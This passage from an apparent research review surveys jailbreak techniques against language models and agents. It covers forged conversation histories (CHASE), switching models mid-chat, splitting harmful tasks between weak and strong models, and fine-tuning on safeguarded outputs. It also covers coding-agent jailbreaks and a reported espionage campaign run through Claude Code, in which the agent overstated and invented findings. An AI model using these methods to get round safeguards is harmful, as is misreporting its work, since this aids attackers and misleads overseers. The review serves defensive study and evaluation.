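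The result against GPT-4.1-mini is far above what the median capability curve would suggest, which is below 31% for any target stronger than its attacker, even with up to 25 attempts. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the safety-oriented system prompt that Panfilov and colleagues gave every target, which would tend to lower their success rates. Even so, SEMA is strong evidence that a less capable model can reliably jailbreak a more capable one.

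The curve describes attackers that merely follow instructions, so SEMA and TROJail, which train their attackers, don't refute it. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that MMLU-Pro might miss a large gain in skill from specialised training, but added that trained attackers often did poorly against newer targets. TROJail found mixed transfer to other models. An attacker trained against Gemma 2 9B averaged 84.6% on the three models it had not trained against, while one trained against Mistral 7B averaged only 55.9%. All of these targets were small open-weight models, so the results are weak evidence about much newer or stronger ones.

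SEMA also did less well against a target with stronger safeguards. Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version and tested it on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It succeeded on 39.0% of HarmBench requests according to the benchmark's own classifier, compared with 35.2% for Crescendo. Under a stricter judge, both scored 15.1%. Neither SEMA's main tests nor TROJail's included a leading commercial model from 2026, so it is unclear whether training can close the much larger gap between a small attacker and the best-protected targets.

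## Combining a weaker model's output with a stronger model's

A weaker model can also help an attacker without writing persuasive messages. The attacker can copy the weaker model's harmful answers into a stronger model's conversation history, have the weaker model do the harmful part of a task after the stronger model has done the difficult part, or train the weaker model on the stronger model's harmless answers. Only the first method requires the stronger model to break its own rules.

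### Borrowing a conversation

*CHASE* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with Qwen1.5-72B, an older open-weight model chosen because it was jailbroken most often of eight candidates. The attacker holds a conversation of four messages and four replies with this model and, if the result is harmful, copies the whole conversation into the target's history as though the target had written the replies. A fixed message then asks the target to continue. Each harmful request can produce up to six such conversations, which the attacker tries one at a time until one works.

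Hao and colleagues call this a multi-turn attack, but the target replies only once per attempt, and another model writes the earlier replies. Like other attacks that use forged replies, it needs more access than an ordinary chat website gives.

A reply counted as a success only if GPT-4 rated it at least 3 out of 5 for harmfulness, HarmBench's classifier marked it as harmful, and at least three of five security specialists agreed. False positives should therefore be rare, although a reply can meet all three conditions without being much use to a criminal. The table shows results on AdvBench. The last two columns show results when the history was changed or a defence was added.

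| Target | Direct request | CHASE | CHASE with a history from DRA | CHASE against a warning in every user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.8% | 98.3% | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 95.8% | 20.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 95.2% | 21.9% | 12.3% |
| ChatGLM-4 | 1.3% | 92.7% | 21.2% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.8% | 85.8% | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2% | 94.6% | 18.5% | 11.5% |
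| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 81.0% | 17.9% | 3.8% |

CHASE beat all eight rival attacks on every target, though by only 0.6 percentage points on Llama 3 70B. All seven targets are old and none is a reasoning model, so these rates are a poor guide to how well CHASE would work against the models of late 2026.

The attacker's gain is also unclear, since the weak model has already given a harmful answer. GPT-4 scored the targets' replies only 0.12 to 0.29 points higher than the borrowed conversations on AdvBench. The targets did more than copy those conversations, but a five-point harmfulness scale may not capture differences in technical quality.

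Hao and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies. In most dialogues, someone who has just explained a subject will explain it further when asked, so a refusal at that point would be inconsistent. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations that the target had actually taken part in. The target's replies became less safe as the conversations went on, even though a classifier generally rated the simulated user's later messages as safer. Earlier compliance may therefore make further compliance more likely. But the user's messages could explain some of the decline, because, as the paper acknowledges, a message can pass the classifier and still serve a harmful aim indirectly.

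Consistency can't be the whole explanation. When Hao and colleagues took the borrowed history from DRA, a single-message attack, success fell to about 20%, even though DRA worked on 75% to 93% of requests when they used it on the targets directly. They attribute the drop to the targets refusing to continue obviously harmful histories. A borrowed history apparently works best if it establishes a pattern of helping without making the harm too obvious.

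Hao and colleagues also tested a simple defence, a warning in every user message to refuse harmful requests, even those that came through the conversation history. This cut the attack's success rate to between 3.8% and 15.4%. They argue that companies rarely use such rules because the rules make products less useful, but in their own tests the warning lowered scores for following ordinary instructions by only 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Screening with LlamaGuard lowered scores by 2.3 to 8.9 points and still let CHASE succeed on at least 68% of requests. The attackers did not adapt to the warning, so its success against them may not last.

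### Switching models within one chat

Some chat products let users change models partway through a conversation, and these products might be only as safe as their weakest model. A user could get a mediocre harmful answer from an older model, then switch to a newer one and ask it to improve the answer. Unlike CHASE, this needs no special access, because the product itself puts the older model's reply into the newer model's history.

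That conclusion holds only if the stronger model continues the pattern in the history. A reasoning model may not, because its new reasoning gives it a chance to reassess the request.

Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026), in *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*, provide evidence for both sides. They tested gpt-oss-20b and three smaller reasoning models from DeepSeek, built on Qwen and Llama. Before each AdvBench request, they inserted up to 16 exchanges in which the model appeared to answer harmful requests. Some histories contained only the unsafe answers, and others also included unsafe reasoning. They also tried putting the same requests, reasoning and answers in the user's message instead of the history. The table shows the share of unsafe final answers with 16 exchanges.

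| Target | No history | Unsafe answers in the history | Unsafe answers and reasoning in the history | The same material in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.00% | 0.00% | 78.75% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek (Qwen3 8B) | 1.00% | 1.75% | 89.00% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek (Llama 3 8B) | 40.75% | 27.05% | 63.25% | 64.50% |
| DeepSeek (Qwen2 14B) | 50.25% | 41.25% | 93.50% | 51.75% |

Unsafe answers alone had almost no effect on the two safer models and made the other two somewhat safer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these models correct themselves as they reason. That protection largely failed when the history also contained unsafe reasoning. On gpt-oss-20b, the unsafe rate was 2.25% with four such exchanges, 42% with eight and 78.75% with 16.

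The column with answers alone is probably the closer match to model switching. Zhou and colleagues assume an unusually flexible interface, since standard ones usually let users write only their own side of the conversation and may filter out reasoning. But Zhou and colleagues used separate questions and answers, whereas a user who switches models would ask for more detail on the same subject, as in CHASE. Neither study tested switching in a real product.

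The last column shows that the placement of the text can matter as much as its content. On three of the four models, the text was far more effective as conversation history than as part of a user's message. Pasting an old model's answer into a new chat may therefore be a weaker attack than switching models mid-conversation, even though the new model reads nearly the same words.

A model might resist a borrowed history by detecting that it did not write the earlier replies. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) using harmless preferences, such as a choice between two kinds of video game. They inserted a reply that contradicted the model's usual choice, then asked for a final answer. In 28% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice but, when asked, did not say that the inserted reply was not its own. In another 4%, it identified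 the reply as not its own but kept the inserted choice. Differences in writing style mainly affected detection, while resistance depended more on whether the reply conflicted with the model's usual preference.

In a separate test with ordinary conversations, most models almost never mentioned that a reply had been replaced unless asked. If the same is true of harmful content, a stronger model doesn't need to recognise a weaker model's reply to resist it. Training the stronger model to refuse harmful requests consistently, whatever the conversation history contains, may help more than training it to recognise such replies.

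A product can also remove the shared history by opening a new chat when the user switches models. Anthropic's earlier help page *How can I change the model version that I'm chatting with?* described this behavior. Anthropic's newer products switch models within a conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers screen each request to the Fable models. If they flag a request in certain areas of cybersecurity, biology or AI development, the app by default sends it to a less capable Opus model in the same chat. The user can switch back to Fable at any time.

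This creates the opportunity described in the weakest-model argument, but Fable's classifiers add a safeguard. They check everything the model reads, including earlier messages, so a flagged request that is still in the conversation can trigger them again. The Opus models also have their own safeguards. For requests outside the classifiers' subjects, such as help with fraud, protection would depend more on the model's own refusals.

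The checks hinder legitimate users. They catch a large share of biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and Anthropic does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research.

### Dividing a task between models

Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult part to a strong, well-protected model and the harmful part to a weak one. In some tests, a person decided how to divide the task. In others, the weak model proposed related harmless problems, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples.

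They also had each model attempt both parts alone, to check whether the benefit came from combining models or just from dividing the task. The single-model figures below are the better of that result and the result of a single direct attempt.

| Task and models | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate flaw (Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus) | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
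| Code with a deliberate flaw (Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 24.3% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts (Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings (Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3) | 2.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because the models are from 2024 or earlier, and current open-weight models could probably do much of this work without help. GPT-4 judged the code and scripts, and no security professional tested them. Still, neither model came close to the combined result by itself in the controls, which supports the main point.

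Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested the idea on harder questions and newer models. They measure the benefit to the attacker as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of a set of tasks, T, that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. If the weak model can already do everything, even a fully successful attack on the strong model adds nothing.

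To leave room for the strong model to help, Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 multiple-choice questions and kept only those that safety-trained Claude models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and that several strong models answered the same way. This left 50 biology questions. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, broke each question into smaller ones, sent them to the strong model, and combined its answers. Each attack could query the strong model up to 12 times per question.

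| Strong model | Direct question | Best of four jailbreaks | Divided question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

The last column uses a version of Qwen that Brown and colleagues trained only on harmless examples to divide questions better. Without this training or the larger number of smaller questions, the rate with GPT-5 was 45.3%.

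Dividing the question beat the best jailbreak by a clear margin on GPT-5 and o3. On the other five models, the two approaches were fairly close or a jailbreak did better. Dividing the question seems most useful against a model that reliably refuses direct requests and resists ordinary jailbreaks.

GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the attacker's gain. GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked directly because it refused, while Qwen scored close to random guessing, which is well above zero on a multiple-choice test. The gain over Qwen is still substantial, and extra computation alone does not explain it, since breaking up harmless questions that the strong model would answer directly made the results worse.

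Brown and colleagues report similar gains when they replace Qwen2.5-7B with other leading open-weight models. As open-weight models improve, attackers will probably need a stronger model for fewer tasks, but they will also be able to split up harder tasks and combine the results.

### Training on harmless answers

An attacker who trains a weak model on a strong model's answers needs the strong model only to collect the training data, whereas an attacker who divides tasks between the two models needs it for every task. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, studied this training method in a hazardous area of chemistry. They collected a strong model's answers to thousands of harmless questions in a related field, filtered out material that could be directly useful for harm, and used the rest to train open-weight models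 whose refusals had already been removed.

They report how much of the gap between the weak and strong models the training closed:

PGR = [m(F) − m(W)] / [m(S) − m(W)]

PGR stands for "performance gap recovered", and m is a model's score on the harmful tasks. W is the weak model before training, F is that model after training, and S is the strong model with its safeguards bypassed. If the weak model scores 2, the strong model 4 and the trained model 2.8, the training has recovered 40% of the gap.

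With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, the average recovery ranged from 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Training on textbooks or on the weak model's own answers instead gave little improvement or made the results worse. Training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers in more distant fields also helped much less, so the gain did not come merely from copying its style.

Answers from a newer teacher, Claude 4 Opus, raised Llama 3.3 70B's recovery to 71.1%. Kaunismaa and colleagues kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the upper end of the scale, so this figure is not the share of Claude 4 Opus's advantage that Llama acquired. Still, Llama became more dangerous because another company released a better teacher, even though Llama's released weights had not changed.

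Safeguards helped somewhat. Llama recovered 50.9% of the gap when trained on the strong model's answers from the harmful field itself, and 33.7% when trained on harmless answers from the most closely related field, so blocking the harmful answers removed about a third of the benefit. A version of Claude with strict classifiers refused 99.92% of the original harmless questions, but training on its answers to a different set of harmless questions still recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for similar training with an unguarded model.

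The percentages are rough estimates because the study used only eight harmful tasks and a language model scored the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The model's choices between answers matched those of human experts 88% of the time, but it detected only 50.9% of deliberately introduced errors. One error can make a whole answer useless in this field, so recovering 40% of the gap in scores does not mean that the instructions work 40% of the time or that the attacker has done 40% of the work needed to build a weapon.

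Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes current classifiers that block attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, which others could use for this kind of training. However, the attack by Kaunismaa and colleagues used ordinary answers, and users can still ask the Opus models for explanations.

### Whether these are jailbreaks

Copying a harmful conversation into a model's history is clearly a jailbreak if the model then gives an answer that its safeguards should prevent. Dividing a task and training on harmless answers are harder to classify. Jones and colleagues say that their method is fundamentally different from jailbreaking because the strong model only does what its developer intended, so the method would work even on a model that nobody could jailbreak.

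That description fits the training attack best. Kaunismaa and colleagues removed directly useful material from the training data, and a provider would normally want its model to answer the remaining questions for an honest user. The biology questions that were split into smaller ones are less clear-cut. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, so its safeguards evidently treated many of them as risky. Disguising the purpose of a question that the provider would want refused is close to a jailbreak, even if the answer looks harmless by itself.

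Whether getting an output counts as a jailbreak can also depend on the provider's policy. Most models will explain basic chemistry, so getting such an explanation breaks no rule. If a provider blocks the whole subject, as the strict classifiers nearly did, getting the same explanation becomes a jailbreak.

A reasonable rule is to call an attack a jailbreak only if the strong model gives something that its own safeguards should have withheld, and to call the rest misuse of a combination of models. The distinction matters for testing because a standard jailbreak test would record no success against a model that answers only harmless questions, however much those answers help an attacker elsewhere.

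Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to test models in combination, and to repeat the tests whenever other companies release new models. This seems right, but nobody can test every combination, and almost any useful model will contribute something to a harmful task. Brown and colleagues' measure offers a practical way to narrow the testing. A developer can compare what an attacker achieves with the new model to what the best freely available models achieve without it, and focus on dangerous tasks where the difference is large.

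Developers of open-weight models have a harder decision, because they can't withdraw copies already downloaded. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that these developers test how dangerous a model could become with further training before releasing it, and allow for better teacher models in future. For closed models, they suggest vetting users before giving them access to sensitive scientific abilities. Anthropic already runs a verification programme for life-science organisations. Such programmes let a provider restrict risky subjects without shutting out every researcher, although they depend on verified users keeping the answers from anyone who might train another model on them.

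## Attacks that depend on a particular tool or work process

A workflow-specific attack works only, or much better, inside a particular work process, such as a coding session. Most products vulnerable to these attacks are agents, in which software passes the model's output to tools, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats until the task is finished.

A researcher can test whether an attack depends on the tool or work process by sending the same messages to the same model without the tools and project files. If the attack works equally well, it is an ordinary multi-turn attack carried out in a coding product. Few studies make this comparison, including the one with the most striking result.

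### The difference from prompt injection

In a workflow-specific jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, and the user is usually the victim. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between a malicious user who asks an agent for something harmful and an outsider who tampers with the results of a harmless request.

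Both kinds of attack can involve a malicious file, but they differ in who wants the harm. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) studied injection through skill files, which contain instructions for a coding agent on how to do a certain type of job. The user asked for an ordinary web app, but the skill file included a step to run a malicious program first. The agents did not run the program in 843 of 5,629 completed runs, but they explicitly refused in only 112 of those. In the others, they often ignored the step or judged it irrelevant to the job. Refusal training is poorly suited to this problem because the user's request is harmless.

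A developer can defend against prompt injection by training a model to trust the user's instructions over anything it finds in a file, but this does not help when the user is the attacker and put the file there.

### The Copilot experiment

Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, tested GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, in the Visual Studio Code editor. They used 204 harmful requests: 75 from HarmBench, 51 from AdvBench and 78 from Hammurabi's Code, a set of harmful programming tasks. Between April and June 2026, they put every request to four models in four ways. In the three one-step baselines, the user asked directly in the chat, told the assistant to answer a request stored in a data file, or asked for a single code edit that would include the harmful material. The fourth was a full coding session, in which the user and the assistant worked on a software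 project over several exchanges. The user supplied the harmful requests but none of the answers.

| Model | Successes in each one-step baseline | Successes in the full session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 204 | 204 of 204 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 204 | 204 of 204 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 of 204 | 204 of 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 204 | 204 of 204 |
| All four | 8 of 816 | 816 of 816 |

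All the baseline successes were on requests from Hammurabi's Code.

In the full session, the assistant wrote the harmful text into a file as part of an ongoing engineering task, not as a reply to a question. Kumar and Maple suggest that the model was by then trying to finish a job, so a refusal would have looked like incomplete work. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly or examine the models' internal states.

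The judging was stricter than in most jailbreak studies. Two experts, who did not know which model had written which answer, counted an answer as a success only if it was specific, could be acted on and did what the request asked. They agreed on all 816 answers. But they appear to have rated only answers from the full sessions, which the researchers had already checked and found harmful. Including some harmless answers would have shown how carefully the experts distinguished them from harmful ones.

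The 816 successes are also not independent. Kumar and Maple describe using a fresh session for each combination of model and condition, and they handled the requests in batches, so the successes may come from as few as four long conversations. Once a model has written one harmful answer into a file, it may be more likely to write the next. Four successes in four independent attempts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 47%. The experiment is strong evidence that the attack can work on all four models, but weaker evidence that it would work nearly every time.

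### What the baselines leave open

Kumar and Maple conclude that the multi-turn coding workflow caused the failure. Their baselines show that neither putting a harmful request in a file nor presenting it as a code edit was enough to cause it. But every baseline took a single step, so the experiment changed both the number of exchanges and the nature of the work at the same time.

| | One step | Several exchanges |
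|---|---|---|
| Request put as a question in chat | 8 of 816 | Not tested |
| Request put as work on files | 8 of 816 in each of two versions | 816 of 816 |

The untested combination matters because multi-turn attacks can be very effective without coding tools. In the Cisco tests described earlier, 73% of such attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded. If the newer Gemini models behave similarly, the number of exchanges could explain much of their result. This explanation seems less likely for the Claude models, since the corresponding figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 11%. However, the Cisco tests used different attacks and different versions of the models.

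Two further experiments would help show which parts of the attack matter. The first would hold the same conversation in a plain chat, with the contents of the files pasted in as text. If this worked as well as the original attack, the coding tools would be unnecessary. The second would keep the project files but make only the final request, in a new session. If this also worked as well as the original, the files would matter more than the exchanges that produced them.

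The study also covers only one product and models from two companies. Kumar and Maple say the results may not extend to other coding assistants, to models used outside an editor or to later versions of the same systems. Because they could not see Copilot's hidden instructions and filters, they cannot tell how much of the failure comes from the models and how much from the rest of the product.

### Agents that receive a single request

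Earlier studies of agents provide part of the missing comparison. In their main tests, the user sends only one message, so any drop in refusals must come from the agent's tools, its surrounding software or the wording of the request.

**Browser agents.** *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on 100 harmful tasks, most of them on imitation websites. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 74% of the matching tasks as a browser agent. The change was smallest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, whose agents attempted 11% and 10% of the tasks.

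The researchers also tested which part of the agent was responsible. Giving the chatbots dummy tools made little difference. Adding a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the request also made little difference, except with Gemini 1.5. Neither tools nor a long context alone can therefore explain GPT-4o's result. The researchers suggest that refusal training included too few examples of agents at work.

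**AgentHarm.** Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 harmful tasks that require an agent to use several simulated tools in a sensible order. They also rewrote some as chat requests that needed no tools. The table shows how often models refused each version, both when asked plainly and when asked with a jailbreak template written for chatbots and lightly adapted for agents.

| Model | Plain request, agent | Plain request, chat | Template, agent | Template, chat |
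|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

All four models refused plain requests less often as agents, but the gap for each Claude model was only about seven percentage points. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/44, which suggests a sample of 44 tasks, so each of those gaps would be three tasks. With the template, the gap was much larger for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent.

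**Coding agents.** *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced JAWS-Bench, a set of tests run mainly with OpenHands, an open-source agent. The paper reports that putting a model inside the agent made attacks succeed 1.6 times as often on average. This comparison used only openly worded requests for malicious programs, in an empty project.

| Model | Without the agent | With the agent |
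|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 15.0% |
| o1 | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.3% | 26.3% |
| Mistral Large | 32.4% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 72.5% |

The factor of 1.6 is the average of seven ratios, which gives a lot of weight to models that started with low rates. The average success rate rose from about 31% to 45%, a factor of 1.4. GPT-4.1's rate fell by more than half, partly because the agent often asked for clarification and got no answer.

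### Extra attempts inside the agent

An agent can give an attacker more than one attempt from a single message. When the model refused in the OpenHands tests, the software automatically sent a message telling it to carry on. Saha and colleagues found that the model often then recast the request as an educational example and wrote the full program. Some of the agent's effect on success rates therefore comes from pressing the model again after a refusal, which a person could also do in an ordinary chat.

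Similarly, the browser agents could each take up to ten steps, and in some logged runs an agent refused several times and then started the task anyway. If GPT-4o had a 12% chance of complying at each of ten independent steps, it would comply at least once in 72% of tasks, close to the measured 74%. The match may well be a coincidence, since the steps of a real run are not independent. But the calculation shows that extra steps alone could raise the compliance rate, so comparing one chat reply with a ten-step agent run does not isolate the effect of the tools.

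A better control would give the chatbot the same number of automatic follow-up messages as the agent. Developers could reduce this risk by making the agent stop at the first clear refusal, but legitimate users would then lose more work whenever a model refused by mistake.

### Files that make the request look ordinary

The other JAWS-Bench tests are closer to workflow-specific attacks. In one, the project contained a single unfinished malicious file. In another, it contained a malicious program spread over several files, with the body of one function missing. The agent had to fill in the missing code.

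Saha and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 32% of requests in an empty project and for 91% of multi-file projects generated from the same set of requests. The comparison is imperfect because completing one function is a smaller task than writing a whole program. Even so, such a large rise, with no further messages from the user, is good evidence that existing files can weaken refusal. It also makes it more believable that the workflow, and not just a long conversation, contributed to the Copilot result.

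However, attackers may gain little from this method. An uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote the complete programs, and the researchers then removed functions from them. Anyone who set up the attack this way would already have the finished program. The method would be more useful if the missing part were too difficult for the weaker model, but these tests did not examine that case.

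A simple instruction to refuse harmful requests reduced compliance in some models but had little or no effect on others. Saha and colleagues told the agent to inspect both the request and the project before starting, and to refuse if either looked harmful. Compliance on the multi-file projects fell by about 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models tested, but hardly changed for Qwen3-235B. In *AgentHarm*, an instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate under the jailbreak template from 13.6% to 89.4%, while Mistral Large 2 still refused none of the requests. The attackers did not adapt to the new instruction in either study.

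### Evidence from 2026

Research on newer agents generally supports the finding that a model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out as an agent. It provides less evidence about long coding sessions like those in the Copilot study.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for runs in which an agent refuses in words but also takes the forbidden action. A test that checks only the agent's text would record such a run as safe. The browser study had already reported this behaviour in some of its logs, but *Mind the GAP* measures it separately.

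*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no violations when models worked as chatbots and violation rates of up to 85% when they had tools. The contrast is less striking than it looks because the study counts operational violations, which a chatbot that can only write text has little opportunity to commit. A more informative comparison would be between the agent's actions and the chatbot's willingness to describe or plan the same actions.

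*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), from October, deals with another problem. A model that rarely refuses anything will behave badly both in chat and as an agent, which says nothing about whether refusals carry over. The paper therefore counts only cases that the model refused in chat:

failure to carry over = (refused in chat but carried out with tools) / (refused in chat)

*Behavior Beyond Text* finds that refusal in text does not reliably carry over to tool use. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 requests in chat and answers the other ten, then carries out 28 of the 100 as an agent, including those ten. It has carried out 18 of the 90 requests it refused in chat, so 20% of its refusals failed to carry over. Some of these failures could be chance, and repeating the chat test would show how many.

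The paper also re-examined an earlier finding that one direction in a model's internal states controls refusal. The finding held only partly across five model architectures, so it would be premature to attribute agents' failures to a single refusal mechanism that switches off when the model uses tools.

Safeguards on current coding agents sometimes interrupt their work. In *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested how coding agents cope with restricted environments, refusals or safeguard notices ended 39 trials with Claude Opus 5, seven each with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and two with Claude Opus 4.8. Many of the messages from Opus 5 concerned cybersecurity. These models are newer than the Claude models in the Copilot study, so the 100% success rate in that study may not apply to them. But the trials were not jailbreak attempts, and a safeguard that stops openly security-related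 work might still miss harmful text that looks like routine project data.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) classifies about half of the attacks it reviewed as specific to agents. About two in five either work unchanged on the underlying model or become stronger when the model has an agent's tools and software. The survey includes prompt injection and other attacks on users, so these shares do not describe jailbreaks alone.

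### Harmful text, working code and completed harm

Studies of agents count different outcomes as success. Kumar and Maple counted harmful answers written into a file, whether or not anyone could have used them successfully. The browser study counted attempts to carry out a harmful task, mostly on imitation sites. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored how much of a task the agent completed, but the tools were simulated and could not affect anyone.

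How close these outcomes are to real harm depends on the request. A threatening message can do harm as soon as it is sent, but malicious code may look convincing and still fail when someone runs it.

Saha and colleagues measured these steps separately. The table averages results for the six models they report in all three settings. Each column shows a share of all requests, counting only the cases that passed the previous step.

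| Project | Agent complied | Code was harmful | Code had no syntax errors | Code ran to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 56% | 54% | 50% | 28% |
| One unfinished file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Several files, one gap | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

When given a single unfinished file, the agents wrote harmful code for 71% of requests, but only 4% of requests led to a program that ran. Safety had little to do with the drop. In about half of these runs, the agent failed at least once to replace the marked gap in the file, and some agents never succeeded. A more competent agent would probably produce more working programs even if it were no more willing to help.

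The test checked that the programs finished without errors, not that they did any damage, so some may have run to the end without doing what the attacker wanted. The programs also ran in an isolated environment with restricted network access, and others may have failed only because of that restriction.

The jailbreak template used with *AgentHarm* left most of the agents' skill intact, unlike many early chatbot jailbreaks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with harmful tasks under the template, it scored 81.9%, compared with 82.0% on similar harmless tasks. GPT-4o scored 84.2% on the harmful tasks and 89.9% on the harmless ones. The tasks were fairly easy, though, and a harder set might reveal a larger loss.

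### A real campaign through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes real attacks that the company detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions.

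In this real-world attack, the attackers' own software split a harmful operation into small technical tasks and gave them to instances of Claude in separate sessions. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own. The software tracked the whole operation and combined the results, so no single instance had to be given its purpose.

Besides dividing the work, the operators deceived Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security companies and saying that it was helping with defensive tests. Professional testers use many of the same techniques with their clients' permission, so a model could judge a single task reasonably and still contribute to a crime. Anthropic's account does not show whether dividing the tasks would have worked without the false story, or how often Claude refused. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, which suggests that the pattern was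 easier to recognise across many requests than in any one of them.

Even in this campaign, the agent's reports were an unreliable measure of success. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. The operators had to check its results, and anyone measuring the harm from such a campaign has to check them too.

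The coding tool may matter less than how attackers organise the work. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. About 80% had misused Claude Code, but risk scores did not differ significantly between accounts that used only chat, only the programming interface or only coding tools. The espionage group received the highest possible score while using 30 attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute its score mainly to the way it linked those techniques into a largely automatic operation. Their sample contains only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so the 80% figure cannot be generalised to all misuse.

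Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this way of working has since spread to every class of cyberattacker the company investigated, from state agencies to individuals. In one case, criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. None of the cyber operations in the report used the Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards. The safeguards may have blocked attackers, or attackers may have preferred models that were less likely to refuse.

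## What it means for a jailbreak to transfer, and why some do

A jailbreak transfers if it works on a system other than the one it was developed on. Researchers test this in several ways, and the same attack can pass one test and fail another.

### Messages, templates and methods

In replay transfer, the attacker sends a new system exactly the messages that worked on the old one. *MultiBreak* reports the share of jailbreaks from a source model that also work on a target. Xu and colleagues also build prompts on one model and test them on another. Replay is most useful to an attacker who can't practise on the target, perhaps because its provider bans accounts that send harmful requests.

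A template is fixed wording into which the attacker inserts different harmful requests. A template that works for most requests in a domain is a universal jailbreak. "Universal" refers to the range of requests, so the same template may fail on another model.

In method transfer, the attacker runs the same procedure again on another model. With Crescendo, for example, the new run will normally produce a different conversation. A high success rate shows that the method works on both models, but the attacker has to repeat the search.

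Replaying a conversation is harder than replaying a single prompt. The new model will usually reply differently, so a later message may refer to something it never wrote. Copying the old model's replies into the history avoids this, but requires the same extra access as CHASE. For an attack on a coding assistant, the attacker would also have to recreate the files and tools.

These differences also matter for comparing models. *Jailbreak Distillation* argues for testing every model on the same prompts, because rerunning an attack on each model produces different prompts, uses unequal amounts of compute, and gives results that can change with small details of the set-up. Shared prompts make the comparison fairer, but they may underestimate what an attacker who adapts to each model can do.

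### A worked example

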